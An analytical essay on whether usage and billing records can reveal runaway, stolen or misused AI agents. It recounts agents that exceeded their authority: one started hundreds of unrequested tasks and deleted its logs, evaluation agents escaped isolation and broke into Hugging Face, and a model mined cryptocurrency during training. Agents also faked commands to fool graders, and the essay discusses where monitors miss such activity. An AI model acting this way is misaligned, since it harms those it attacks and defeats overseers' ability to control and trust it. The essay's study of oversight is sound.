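Grid operators practise tracing malicious jobs. LCG-France's *SSC-19.03* (2019) describes an exercise that sent simulated malware in bulk to 62 centres, where it could load processors heavily to imitate cryptocurrency mining. It was the first such exercise in which a collaboration took part in tracing pilot jobs, which it submits in its own name and then fills with its members' work. The exercise tested how security teams from different organisations would respond to an incident, which is a different task from discovering one in accounting records.

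The lack of a known case in which accounting exposed misuse is weak evidence that it cannot, because centres may not publish how they discover misuse. But organisations in research grids have routinely exchanged records for years without using them to look for misuse. Even if they looked, they would need a way to distinguish misuse from legitimate work, since cryptocurrency mining and physics analysis can both keep a processor fully occupied.

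## Telling runaway or unauthorised use from ordinary heavy use

In May 2026, an agent meant to scan a hobbyist computer network ran up a bill of $6,531 in about a day, and its operator shut it down. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day for work, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). A reviewer can't tell from the size of the bill which of these is a problem. The fifth premise of the case for oversight is that the activity of concern looks different from normal use. Whether it does depends partly on what the reviewer compares it with.

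### What to compare an agent's use with

Suppose a firm's agent has a budget of $200 a day and usually spends about $150. One day it spends $600. Whether anyone notices depends on the method:

- Fixed threshold: the seller flags every account that spends more than $1,000 a day. It does not flag this one.
- The account's past: the seller flags any account that spends more than three times its usual amount, which here means $450. It flags the agent.
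- Similar accounts: the seller compares the agent with other customers' agents that do the same kind of work. If those spend anywhere from $50 to $2,000 a day, $600 is unremarkable.
- The declared task and budget: the firm has stated in advance what the agent is for and how much it may spend. The agent breaks the declaration as soon as it passes $200.

A fixed threshold needs no history, but it suits only accounts of similar size. Comparing an account with its own past adjusts for size but doesn't work for new accounts. Comparing it with similar accounts works from the first day, provided the seller can tell which accounts are similar. A seller can make all three checks with its own records. Comparing an agent's use with what it is supposed to be doing requires the principal to tell someone what that is.

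As well as money, the declaration can cover the models the agent may use, the types of machine it may rent and the number of sub-agents it may start. The type of processor might then reveal a training run that nobody asked for, even if the cost looked normal.

The $600 might also be legitimate, for example because the firm launched a product that day. The seller cannot know this, but the firm knew about the launch and could have raised the budget beforehand.

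### Three agents that overspent

A global financial services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Mandiant, Google's security company, reported the case in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), and Churchill retold it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026). Churchill does not say who noticed the problem or how. The agent could write directly to the company's billing databases and disrupted live transactions, so staff may have noticed the disruption before they saw any cost.

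In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026), the network engineer Lan Tian recounts how somebody set an agent to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise internet routing, mostly with small, cheap servers. The operator had given the agent a deadline and full access to an account with Amazon's cloud service, AWS, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). The agent chose to use five large servers with 48 processors each. It then submitted its setup instructions to AWS repeatedly, and each submission duplicated the equipment. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

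The agent's operator noticed about a day later, when the $6,531.30 charge reached their card. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of DN42, the hobby network the agent was scanning, had noticed it earlier because it filed requests in their public registry and joined their chat channels (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). They argued with it and tried to trap it in pointless work. They could see what it was planning but not what it was spending, and they could not switch it off.

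The third case is the most expensive and the least certain. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (2026), Cross reports that on 10 July a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to check the user interface of one part of a product. The agent started 826 more tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and moved on to work on server software, security and releases. It also deleted most of its own logs. The user had set no spending limits or alerts.

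Cross doesn't say who noticed the spending or how, and the case became public only on 26 September. The $78,000 is an estimate. Cross seems to be the only source for the details, and Cross's article on DN42 mistakes Lan Tian for the agent's operator, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are right, the average task cost about $94, and an alert set at $100 per task could have missed most of them even though the total was extraordinary.

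### Stolen model accounts

Thieves also run up large bills with other people's access to AI models, a crime known as LLMjacking. They often resell the access, according to *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026). *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Google has seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and total costs of up to $1 million. As in revenue share fraud on mobile networks, the thief earns more the longer the owner doesn't notice.

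In two smaller cases, the owners learned of unauthorised use from a payment card or a bill. InfoQ describes a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. Attackers copied access keys from one of its servers and used them to call Claude models, which cost $14,000 in a single day, and the agency found out from its payment card. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* reports that someone found an exposed key belonging to Jesse Davies, an Australian AI consultant, and used it to send more than 60,000 requests overnight. Davies discovered the bill of about $18,400 in the morning.

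Neither theft resembled the account's normal use. The agency's charge for one day was more than 900 times its usual monthly bill, so even a crude comparison with past spending would have detected the theft within the first few dollars. The agency lost so much because the figures arrived late.

Theft from a heavy user is harder to spot. A thief who adds $500 a day to an account that already spends $7,000 raises the total by about 7%, well within the variation a reviewer would expect. Criminals can also spread their use over many accounts. Mandiant has seen criminals register accounts automatically and pool them behind proxy servers (intermediaries that pass on requests) to get round billing limits and safety measures. If a group spends $100,000 a day evenly through 1,000 accounts, each account spends only $100. Mandiant suggests that model providers look for the network equipment behind such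 pools. Providers that compared findings might recognise a pool that no single provider could see in full.

### Hard caps and late alerts

Spending alerts are delayed when the data behind them is delayed. On AWS, cost figures can be up to 24 hours old, according to InfoQ, and the budget tool uses the same figures. A customer can set the tool to block further spending once a budget runs out, but by then an agent may have been overspending for a day, so the block is much weaker than a true hard cap.

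The table shows how soon spending would have reached a $1,000 cap in each case, assuming a steady rate and, for the exposed key, a ten-hour night.

| Case | Cost | How the victim found out | Time to reach $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | About $50,000 in under an hour | Not reported | At most about 72 seconds |
| Network scan | $6,531 in about a day | Card charge | 3 hours 40 minutes |
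| Coding agent | Estimated $78,000 | Not reported | Unknown |
| Agency's stolen key | $14,000 in a day | Card charge | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Consultant's exposed key | About $18,400 overnight | Found the bill in the morning | About 33 minutes |

A person who received an instant alert might have stopped the network scan in time, but hardly the ledger agent.

A limit that a seller calls a cap may not stop spending either. Davies had a budget of about $7, which only triggered warnings, and a cap of about $1,400, which the attacker exceeded more than tenfold. Tech & Business, which summarised the story, reports that the account was upgraded when its spending crossed $1,000, which may explain why the cap did not hold. Google later waived the charge.

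InfoQ suggests watching what an agent does instead of what it costs. AWS logs the launch of a server or a call to a model within minutes, but the cost can take up to a day to appear. Mobile carriers separated their fraud warnings from their billing files for much the same reason. An alert for the launch of any large AWS server would have revealed the network scan almost at once. Better still, AWS customers can block an account from renting expensive machines or using models it doesn't need.

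Each of the three runaway agents appears to have spent its money at a single seller. The network scan used AWS, the coding agent used OpenAI, and *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the ledger agent's costs as one cloud bill. A hard cap at that seller, based on live figures, would have limited the loss each time. It would not have undone the damage to the financial company's transactions, and some of that damage may have happened before the agent reached the cap.

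Accounting between organisations would therefore have added almost nothing to spending control in these cases. The one partial exception is the case of the coding agent that deleted its own logs. The agent presumably couldn't reach the seller's usage records, so the user could learn from them how much it had used and when, but not why. Even that requires only a record shared between one seller and one customer.

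These cases over-represent large single bills, because a $50,000 bill attracts attention. A firm that loses $10,000 to an agent through small charges at 20 sellers might never trace the cause, let alone publish it. Even so, no published incident seems to match the four-seller example, so the argument for combining sellers' records to control costs currently rests on hypothetical cases. A firm without a hard cap at each seller would gain more by setting those caps first.

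### When the task still succeeds

A runaway agent does not always fail visibly. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), from Nanyang Technological University and three other universities, shows that an attacker who controls a tool can lead an agent through a long series of unnecessary steps while the agent still gives the right answer. According to Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026), this raised the cost of a request by up to 658 times and energy use by 100 to 560 times across six models.

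Software that screened the agent's instructions or checked its answers seldom detected the attack, because both looked normal and only the cost and delay were excessive. Usage records therefore have an advantage over other monitoring here, if someone examines them closely enough. At the largest increase achieved, a request that normally costs a fifth of a cent would cost about $1.32. Ten of these would add $13 to the day's total, which nobody would notice in an account that spends $150 a day. Dividing the cost of each kind of request by the number of requests would expose them immediately.

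This comparison requires records that identify the task as well as the account. It would also miss a more patient attacker. The figure of 658 is the maximum from tests on standard benchmarks. If an attacker only doubled an agent's costs, the increase would be hard to distinguish from a difficult week's work, and because the tasks succeed, nobody would have another reason to investigate.

### Why most alarms would be false

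When misuse is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this point about software that detects intruders on computer networks, and the argument applies equally to usage records.

Suppose that a reviewer examines a million account-days, each of which is one account's use on one day. Ten of them involve runaway or unauthorised use. The detector catches 99% of the bad account-days and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It therefore raises about 9.9 true alarms, on average, and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,990). The share of alarms that are real is:

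9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Even if a detector caught all ten bad account-days, only about 1% of its alarms would be correct, because the 1,000 false alarms would remain. The reviewer needs a way to dismiss false alarms, and pooled records and declared budgets could help.

Pooled records can explain a sudden increase. If a firm moves its work from one model provider to another, the firm's spending with the new provider might triple while its pooled total stays the same. Declared budgets can explain a large job that the principal approved in advance. Suppose that pooled records clear 90% of false alarms but also 10% of true ones, perhaps because another job ended on the day an agent ran away, and that declared budgets clear 95% of false alarms and every bad account-day exceeds its budget.

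| What the reviewer uses | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector alone | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The detector and pooled records | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |
| The detector and declared budgets | 9.9 | 50 | 17% |
| All of them | 8.9 | 5 | 64% |

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones for AI agents. The last row also assumes that the two checks' errors are independent. An unexpected rush of customers could raise a firm's spending at every seller and push it over its budget on the same day, so neither check would clear the alarm.

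The table leaves out another benefit of pooling. Pooled records can trigger a true alarm where no single seller would have raised one, as in the four-seller example. They can also reduce false alarms. If four sellers each ran this detector on the same firm and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% if one detector ran on the combined figures.

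A detector can be worth having even if only 1% of its alarms are real. If each alarm costs $15 to investigate, finding a real case costs about $1,500, which is worth paying to stop a $50,000 loss but not a $500 one. Automatic blocking is harder to justify, because the seller would cut off about 100 honest customers for every account it rightly blocked.

The workload also depends on who receives the alarms. A central reviewer who spent 15 minutes on each would need about 250 hours to check the alarms from the million account-days. If those account-days all fell on one day, checking them within a day would take more than 30 people. But the owner of any one account would receive a false alarm only about once in 1,000 days, and could probably tell at a glance whether the spending was intended. Sellers could therefore ask the owner first, as banks do with unusual card payments. A firm with 1,000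 agents on separate accounts would get about one false alarm a day, which is still manageable. Asking the owner does not help when the owner is misusing the account.

### Why past use is a weak guide

The use of agents is growing very quickly, which makes false alarms more of a problem. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many.

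Growth of 50-fold over seven months is about 75% a month if the rate is steady. An alert set at five times a researcher's use in November would have gone off before the end of February, even though nothing was wrong. A reviewer can avoid this by updating the baseline, for example by comparing each day with the average of the previous seven. But an agent that increases its unauthorised use by 5% a day would never exceed that average by more than about 21%. After 60 days it would be using almost 19 times as much as at the start, and an alert set at twice the average would never have gone off.

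Use can also jump overnight for harmless reasons. The software developer Schmalbach found that sessions used 2.25 times as many tokens after a switch from GPT-5.5 to its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the number of sessions hardly changed and the basic prices per token were the same. To a seller comparing the account's current use with its past use, the change of model would look like an agent doing twice as much work.

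A few jobs can make up much of a single account's total use. The software company Relux Works examined 3,808 of its coding sessions for *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* and found that 52 of them had used half of all input tokens. On average, each of the 52 used about 72 times as many as each of the other sessions. They ran in a mode that keeps an agent working towards a goal, and the company complains that the agent repeatedly reread its instructions and earlier work just to check whether something had finished. People had authorised these sessions, but much of the use was waste, so even someone who knew all the facts might be unsure whether to call them runaway.

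Long jobs with many sub-agents are just as difficult to judge. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that one prompt ran for 23 hours and used 3.57 billion tokens, about two-thirds of them through 22 sub-agents. Without knowing what the prompt requested, a reviewer could not distinguish this job from the 826 tasks that Codex reportedly started on its own.

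Comparing an account with similar ones does not solve the problem, because similar people use agents very differently. Cross reports that the median OpenAI researcher was spending over $600 a day by mid-August, while the top tenth, who have broadly similar jobs, were reportedly spending more than $7,000. Authorised use can also be larger than any of the three incidents. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent software OpenClaw and later joined OpenAI, had a monthly OpenAI bill of $1.3 million, or about $43,000 a day (The Next Web, *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*).

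### What declared budgets can and cannot fix

A declared budget avoids most of these difficulties because it does not depend on past use. If a researcher needs 50 times as many tokens as last year, their employer can approve the increase, and the higher spending is no longer suspicious. A new agent can have a budget on its first day. With a budget of $100 per anomaly, the ledger agent would have run out after about 30 calls at its average cost per call, which would have taken roughly seven seconds.

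If the seller enforces the budget as a hard cap, nobody has to detect overspending, and a thief who steals the account can spend only what is left. Accounting between organisations is most clearly useful when there are several sellers, because it lets a principal set one limit that applies across all of them.

The budget has to come from the principal, not the agent. In the DN42 case, the agent's own plan included large servers, with spare capacity in case some failed. If AWS had compared the agent's purchases with that plan, the first five servers would have matched it. The repeated copies might have stood out, but the plan itself was already far too expensive. The operator presumably had something cheaper in mind but had never set a figure.

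Setting a budget is difficult when similar jobs can differ in cost by a factor of 72. A budget that is too low will interrupt good work, so a firm is likely to set it high. But an agent given ten times what it needs can waste nine-tenths of the money, or spend it on something else, before anyone hears about it. Budgets also go out of date as use grows. If use grows by 75% a month, a budget that starts at twice the normal level needs raising after about five weeks. A manager who has to approve increases that often for every agent may soon stop reading the requests.

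Declared budgets work best against runaway tasks, which tend to exceed any sensible limit. They are much less useful when an agent uses an approved account for an unapproved purpose but stays within budget. Checking use against a list of permitted machines and models will catch some of this. But an agent allowed 1,000 calls to a model could make 900 for its task and 100 for something else without breaking any limit. If the calls are of similar length, they will look alike in the seller's records.

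## Harmful activity that usage records do not reveal

A usage record measures how much an agent used, not what for, so model calls spent planning a break-in at another company can look the same as calls for ordinary work. Many kinds of harm also need very little usage. Suppose a law firm's agent makes 1,000 model calls a day, at 2 cents each, to summarise contracts. If it uses ten of those calls one day to find confidential terms and send them to a rival, the bill is still $20, and the leak accounts for 20 cents of it.

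### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with a task and a budget, and many ran for days. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, a store on OpenAI's network, and some discovered they could leave messages there.

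*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and all three examined the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the software they thought would mark their work, and most of them attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how that software worked. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's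 datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Staff at the two companies had several chances to notice.

| Date | What raised the alarm | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in an earlier run were probing OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | Heavy use by agents had made Artifactory unavailable | OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control, closed the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
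| About 13 July | Hugging Face's software connected several security signals | Hugging Face shut the intruders out without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19 July | Agents made unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems | OpenAI began stopping the active runs |
| 20 July | Credentials in the agents' files matched ones stolen from Hugging Face | The companies connected the two cases |

OpenAI took nine days after the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials to realise that its own agents might be responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

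### What usage records could have shown

Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a bill, a token count or a spending alert among the signals. Neither says whether anyone checked such records, so it is unknown whether usage data played any part.

A spending check would probably have raised no alarm. OpenAI had approved the evaluation and was serving the models itself. It had given some agents far more tokens than its customers can use, to find the limits of the agents' abilities, so an agent could attack Hugging Face without exceeding its budget.

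OpenAI found that agents with larger token allowances were more likely to use the message board. Even so, a long run was weak evidence of misconduct. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the least that "tens of thousands" can mean, only 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. Nobody outside the company can check whether the attackers used more tokens than the other agents, because OpenAI removed the agents' budgets from the investigators' report to protect its intellectual property.

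The attack's rate of activity was also unremarkable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or roughly 290 an hour. The accounting agent that got stuck on a corrupted ledger entry made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, so an alert based on volume would have caught that agent long before it caught the intruders.

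It might also have caught the investigators. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model calls in six days, much of it through agents that directed large groups of sub-agents. That is about $67,000 a day, more than the ledger agent's entire bill.

Artifactory's records would have been more revealing than token counts. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, agents added about 1.1 million entries to the main message board, mostly fragments of files, or more than 900 per participating agent. An agent that only needs to install software has little reason to create hundreds of entries. The same part of the store held almost 19 million other entries, and the investigators thought fewer than 5% of them looked like ordinary use. A count of entries per agent would probably have revealed the board within hours. But until early July many agents shared one set of credentials for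 the store, so its records could not have shown which agents were responsible.

Hugging Face had a similar difficulty because the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed online, so its account records would have pointed to those users. The companies eventually established responsibility by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. This resembles reconciliation, except that the companies matched credentials and a server name instead of totals, which would have been much weaker evidence.

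### Cryptocurrency mining during training

Usage records may not reveal misuse even when it consumes a lot of computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a model called ROME. The model practised tasks by calling tools and running code, and was rewarded for success. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining.

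The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. But the violations came back at irregular intervals in several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the model's logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The model had diverted some of the training processors to mining, although nobody had prompted it to and its tasks did not require it.

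According to the paper, the first signal came from security monitoring, not from the graphs that track training. The paper does not mention any usage or cost record as a signal. It says the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs, but it gives no amounts.

A bill for rented processors would hardly have helped to detect the cryptocurrency mining. Suppose a company rents 1,000 processors for training at $2 an hour each, or $48,000 a day, and a model diverts 2% of them to mining. The mining uses $960 worth of processor time a day, but the daily bill is still $48,000. Training would slow by about 2%, which the team might attribute to ordinary faults. If the company then rented more processors to catch up, the records would show the extra cost as training.

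### Activity outside the records

OpenAI and the ROME team could at least have counted the processor-hours that their models used. Some use leaves no record with any seller.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own infrastructure to study more than 17,000 recorded events. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. No model provider had a usage record of this work, just as none would have a record of a harmful agent running on private hardware. A reviewer who treated all unmetered use as suspicious would therefore have suspected Hugging Face, even though it was investigating an attack on itself.

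When agents steal computing, their usage is recorded under somebody else's name. During the July attack, agents broke into a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. Modal's records would have attributed that use to the customer. The agents mainly needed the environment to reach the internet and run scripts, which takes little computing, so the customer might not have noticed a change in the bill. The reports do not say whether the bill changed.

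Agents also created accounts. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up on Artifactory. The accounts gave the agents control over the store but no money to spend. Some agents also tried to open accounts at Hugging Face, though OpenAI has not seen evidence that any succeeded.

None of these reports describes an agent that paid for its own computing. The ROME incident comes closest, because cryptocurrency mining can turn a company's processor time into money that does not appear in the company's accounts. But *Let It Flow* does not report whether the mining earned anything or who would have received the money.

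### Records that an agent can change

An agent may be able to alter records of its own activity. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands, where the transcript did not match what the agent had run, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests. The agents were trying to deceive the automated marker and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes, which would be harder to find.

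OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the two reports refer to different logs.

A counterparty's copy of the records is stronger evidence because the agent normally can't write to it. The coding agent that reportedly deleted its own logs presumably did not delete the seller's. Several agents in the July incident recognised that the logs in their own environment were not the authoritative copy.

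An intruder who controls the counterparty's computers could alter its copy of the records. In July, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and of parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The investigators' copy of the message board dated from 20 July, after agents had gained control of the store that held the board. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages. They found no successful attempt but could not rule one out. If a seller sends each record to the home organisation promptly, an intruder has to change both copies to hide the use.

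This protection is missing when an AI company runs agents on its own models and computers, because no outside seller keeps a second copy. Such agents have misbehaved in more than the two incidents described here. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 examined agents that AI companies use internally and documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder.

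### Whether records limit the scale of harm

Defenders of usage records can reply that a large or lasting operation needs resources. Even if records don't reveal what an agent is doing, they might show how big a hidden operation could be. Let M be the daily cost of metered use whose purpose nobody has checked, S the value of stolen or unmetered use, and c the lowest daily cost of running one agent. The number of agents, N, that could be doing something unwanted is then limited:

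N ≤ (M + S) / c

Suppose a firm has not checked what $1,000 of its agents' daily use was for, and an agent costs at least $50 a day to run. If S is zero, at most 20 agents can be working on something else.

Cheaper models weaken this limit. If the cost of the same work falls 13-fold in a year, $1,000 a day will pay for 260 agents instead of 20. Stolen computing is a worse problem because the firm cannot measure it. If agents also take $50 a day from each of 100 stolen accounts, S is $5,000 and the limit at the original price rises to 120, but the firm would still calculate a limit of 20 from its own records.

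In the July incident, nobody had checked what each agent in the evaluation was doing, so M covered the whole evaluation. The limit was therefore the total number of agents running, which was in the tens of thousands. About 700 agents joined the attack, so the limit was correct but far too loose to be useful.

The incident does support the claim that large operations depend on resources. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, and the investigators could not establish why. All eleven agents identified as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. OpenAI could therefore have ended most of the attack by stopping the evaluation, if it had known the attack was happening.

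A small operation can still do serious harm. A single agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and the next day discovered a flaw that exposed credentials for the company's production systems. A guarantee that no more than 20 agents were misbehaving would not have ruled this out. The other agents then took the attack much further, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have. Limiting the scale of an operation would probably reduce the damage, but would not put a maximum on it.

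The Artifactory outage is the only point in the incident where heavy use is known to have raised an alarm. The alert came late, nine days after agents gained administrator control on 26 June. OpenAI repaired the store but the alert did not lead it to ask why the agents were using the store so heavily. Testing resumed two days later, and by 8 July agents had built a new message board.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

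A company can also monitor an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the computers it contacts, or the reasoning that many models write out as they work through a task.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | How much an account used, and when | The purpose, and anything free or unmetered |
| Monitoring actions | What the agent did and which systems it contacted | Misuse that looks like routine work |
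| Monitoring reasoning | Why the agent acted, if it wrote its reasons down | Unwritten reasons, and agents on other people's computers |

Alerts about actions exposed the mining in the ROME incident and the break-in at Hugging Face, and they led OpenAI to its own agents on 19 July. But an alert does not always show whether an action is acceptable. The agents that probed OpenAI's network on 27 June were taking part in a hacking test, which may be why staff let them continue.

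An agent's reasoning can resolve that doubt. One agent in the attack wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." No usage record could show so clearly that the agent knew it was exceeding its authority. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and evaluations. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the claim in hindsight and gives no false-alarm rate.

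Reading agents' reasoning also takes a lot of work. Many of the transcripts in the July investigation ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Companies without access to the transcripts cannot read the reasoning at all. During the attack, Hugging Face could observe what the intruders did on its servers but could not see their reasoning.

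Usage records are much smaller than transcripts and contain none of their text, so a company can check them for every agent and share them more easily. They can help it decide which transcripts to read first. A reviewer at OpenAI who had counted entries on Artifactory would not have known what the agents were planning, but could have started with the transcripts of agents that had created hundreds of entries in a store meant for installing software.

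## Who would keep, share and act on the records

The sixth premise is that whoever receives the records has both a reason to act on them and the power to do so. OpenAI had both in July 2026, because it was running its own agents on its own models. When an agent buys from other companies, the seller can cut the agent off at once but has a reason not to, because it earns money from the agent's use. The home organisation has a reason to act because it pays the bill, but it may not see the bill for weeks.

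### A $10,000 overrun

Suppose a firm's agent gets stuck in a loop and uses $1,000 worth of model calls an hour for ten hours. Serving the calls costs the provider 40 cents per dollar charged. If the provider sends a monthly invoice and the firm pays it, the firm loses $10,000 and the provider makes $6,000. The provider might still warn the firm, to keep it as a customer or avoid a dispute. Amazon reduced the bill for the DN42 scan and Google waived the charge on the stolen key, but only afterwards and at their own discretion.

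Mobile carriers changed the incentive by making the visited carrier liable for fraud on calls it reports late. A similar rule for agents could bar a seller from collecting payment for usage it reports more than an hour after it occurs. The table applies this invented rule to the overrun and assumes that the firm takes half an hour to stop the agent if it reads a report.

| What happens | Total usage | Firm pays | Provider's profit or loss |
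|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, monthly invoice | $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 profit |
| Rule applies, provider reports once, after ten hours | $10,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 loss |
| Rule applies, provider reports hourly, firm stops the agent | $1,500 | $1,500 | $900 profit |
| Rule applies, provider reports hourly, firm ignores the reports | $10,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 profit |

Under the rule, the provider is $3,900 better off reporting every hour than once at the end, even though the hourly reports lead the firm to stop the agent. The firm has a reason to read the reports, because it pays for whatever it ignores. But the provider still earns most when it reports on time and the firm doesn't read the reports, so it might send the figures in a file that few customers open. The contract would have to specify where the reports go and in what form.

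The rule would also give customers free computing whenever a meter broke down. If 1% of usage accidentally went unreported for an hour, the provider would have to raise its prices by about 1% to make up the loss. A narrower version could cancel only late-reported charges above a budget the customer had declared in advance.

No version of this tracking helps if the firm wants its agent to do something harmful, because the reports would go to the firm, which already knows.

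### Five possible record-holders

| Record-holder | What it sees | What it can stop | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home organisation | Its own agents' spending, if sellers report it, and what the agents are for | Its own agents, while it controls them | Its owners and customers |
| Cloud or model provider | Every customer's use of its own service | Access to that service | Its owners, customers and regulators |
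| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount, across many sellers | Payments on its own network | Its owners, banks and financial regulators |
| Clearing house | Usage at every seller that takes part | Nothing, unless members let it approve purchases | The members that fund it |
| Public authority | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever the law lets it prohibit | Legislators and courts |

For a runaway task, the home organisation is the obvious choice because it loses the money, knows what the agent was meant to do and can switch it off. GLEIF also points out that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. The home organisation is the wrong choice only when it is careless or is itself behind the misuse.

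A payment network could have added up the four $60 purchases in the four-seller example if the agent had used the same card each time. This is becoming practical, as GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have been processing purchases by agents since December 2025. But a payment record is a poor substitute for a usage record. If an agent buys $5,000 of credit from a model provider, the network records one payment, regardless of how the agent uses the credit. The networks also earn fees on what agents spend. GLEIF is also concerned about concentration, because Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe are reportedly building a joint platform for stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to ordinary currencies.

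A clearing house could catch a thief who takes a little from each of many accounts. But many of the members funding it would be sellers, who might be slow to pay for alarms that reduce their sales, so buyers would need seats on its board.

Only a public authority can act against both a home organisation and its sellers, including companies that never agreed to take part. It would probably be too slow to stop the $10,000 overrun, which is over in ten hours. It is better suited to investigating home organisations that ignore their own records. For that, it needs access to particular records when it has reason to suspect a problem, not a copy of every record.

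### Cloud providers as overseers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, should help governments oversee developers of the most advanced AI. It compared cloud providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and help prevent illegal payments. Cloud providers would keep records of customers' computing, verify what customers said they were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. They would also help protect AI models from theft.

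Much of this looked practical because providers already hold billing information and basic data on how customers use their machines. Heim and colleagues rated keeping records and closing accounts as highly feasible. They thought providers could probably recognise a very large training run or large-scale use of a finished model, but could not check the details without seeing the customer's code or data.

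The same limit applies to enforcement. The paper gives the example of disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm, but it rates action against a particular model, rather than a whole account, as impossible without access to code or data. A provider that suspected one agent might have to cut off every agent on the account. It could instead take milder measures, such as slowing the account down or limiting its computing power while somebody investigates.

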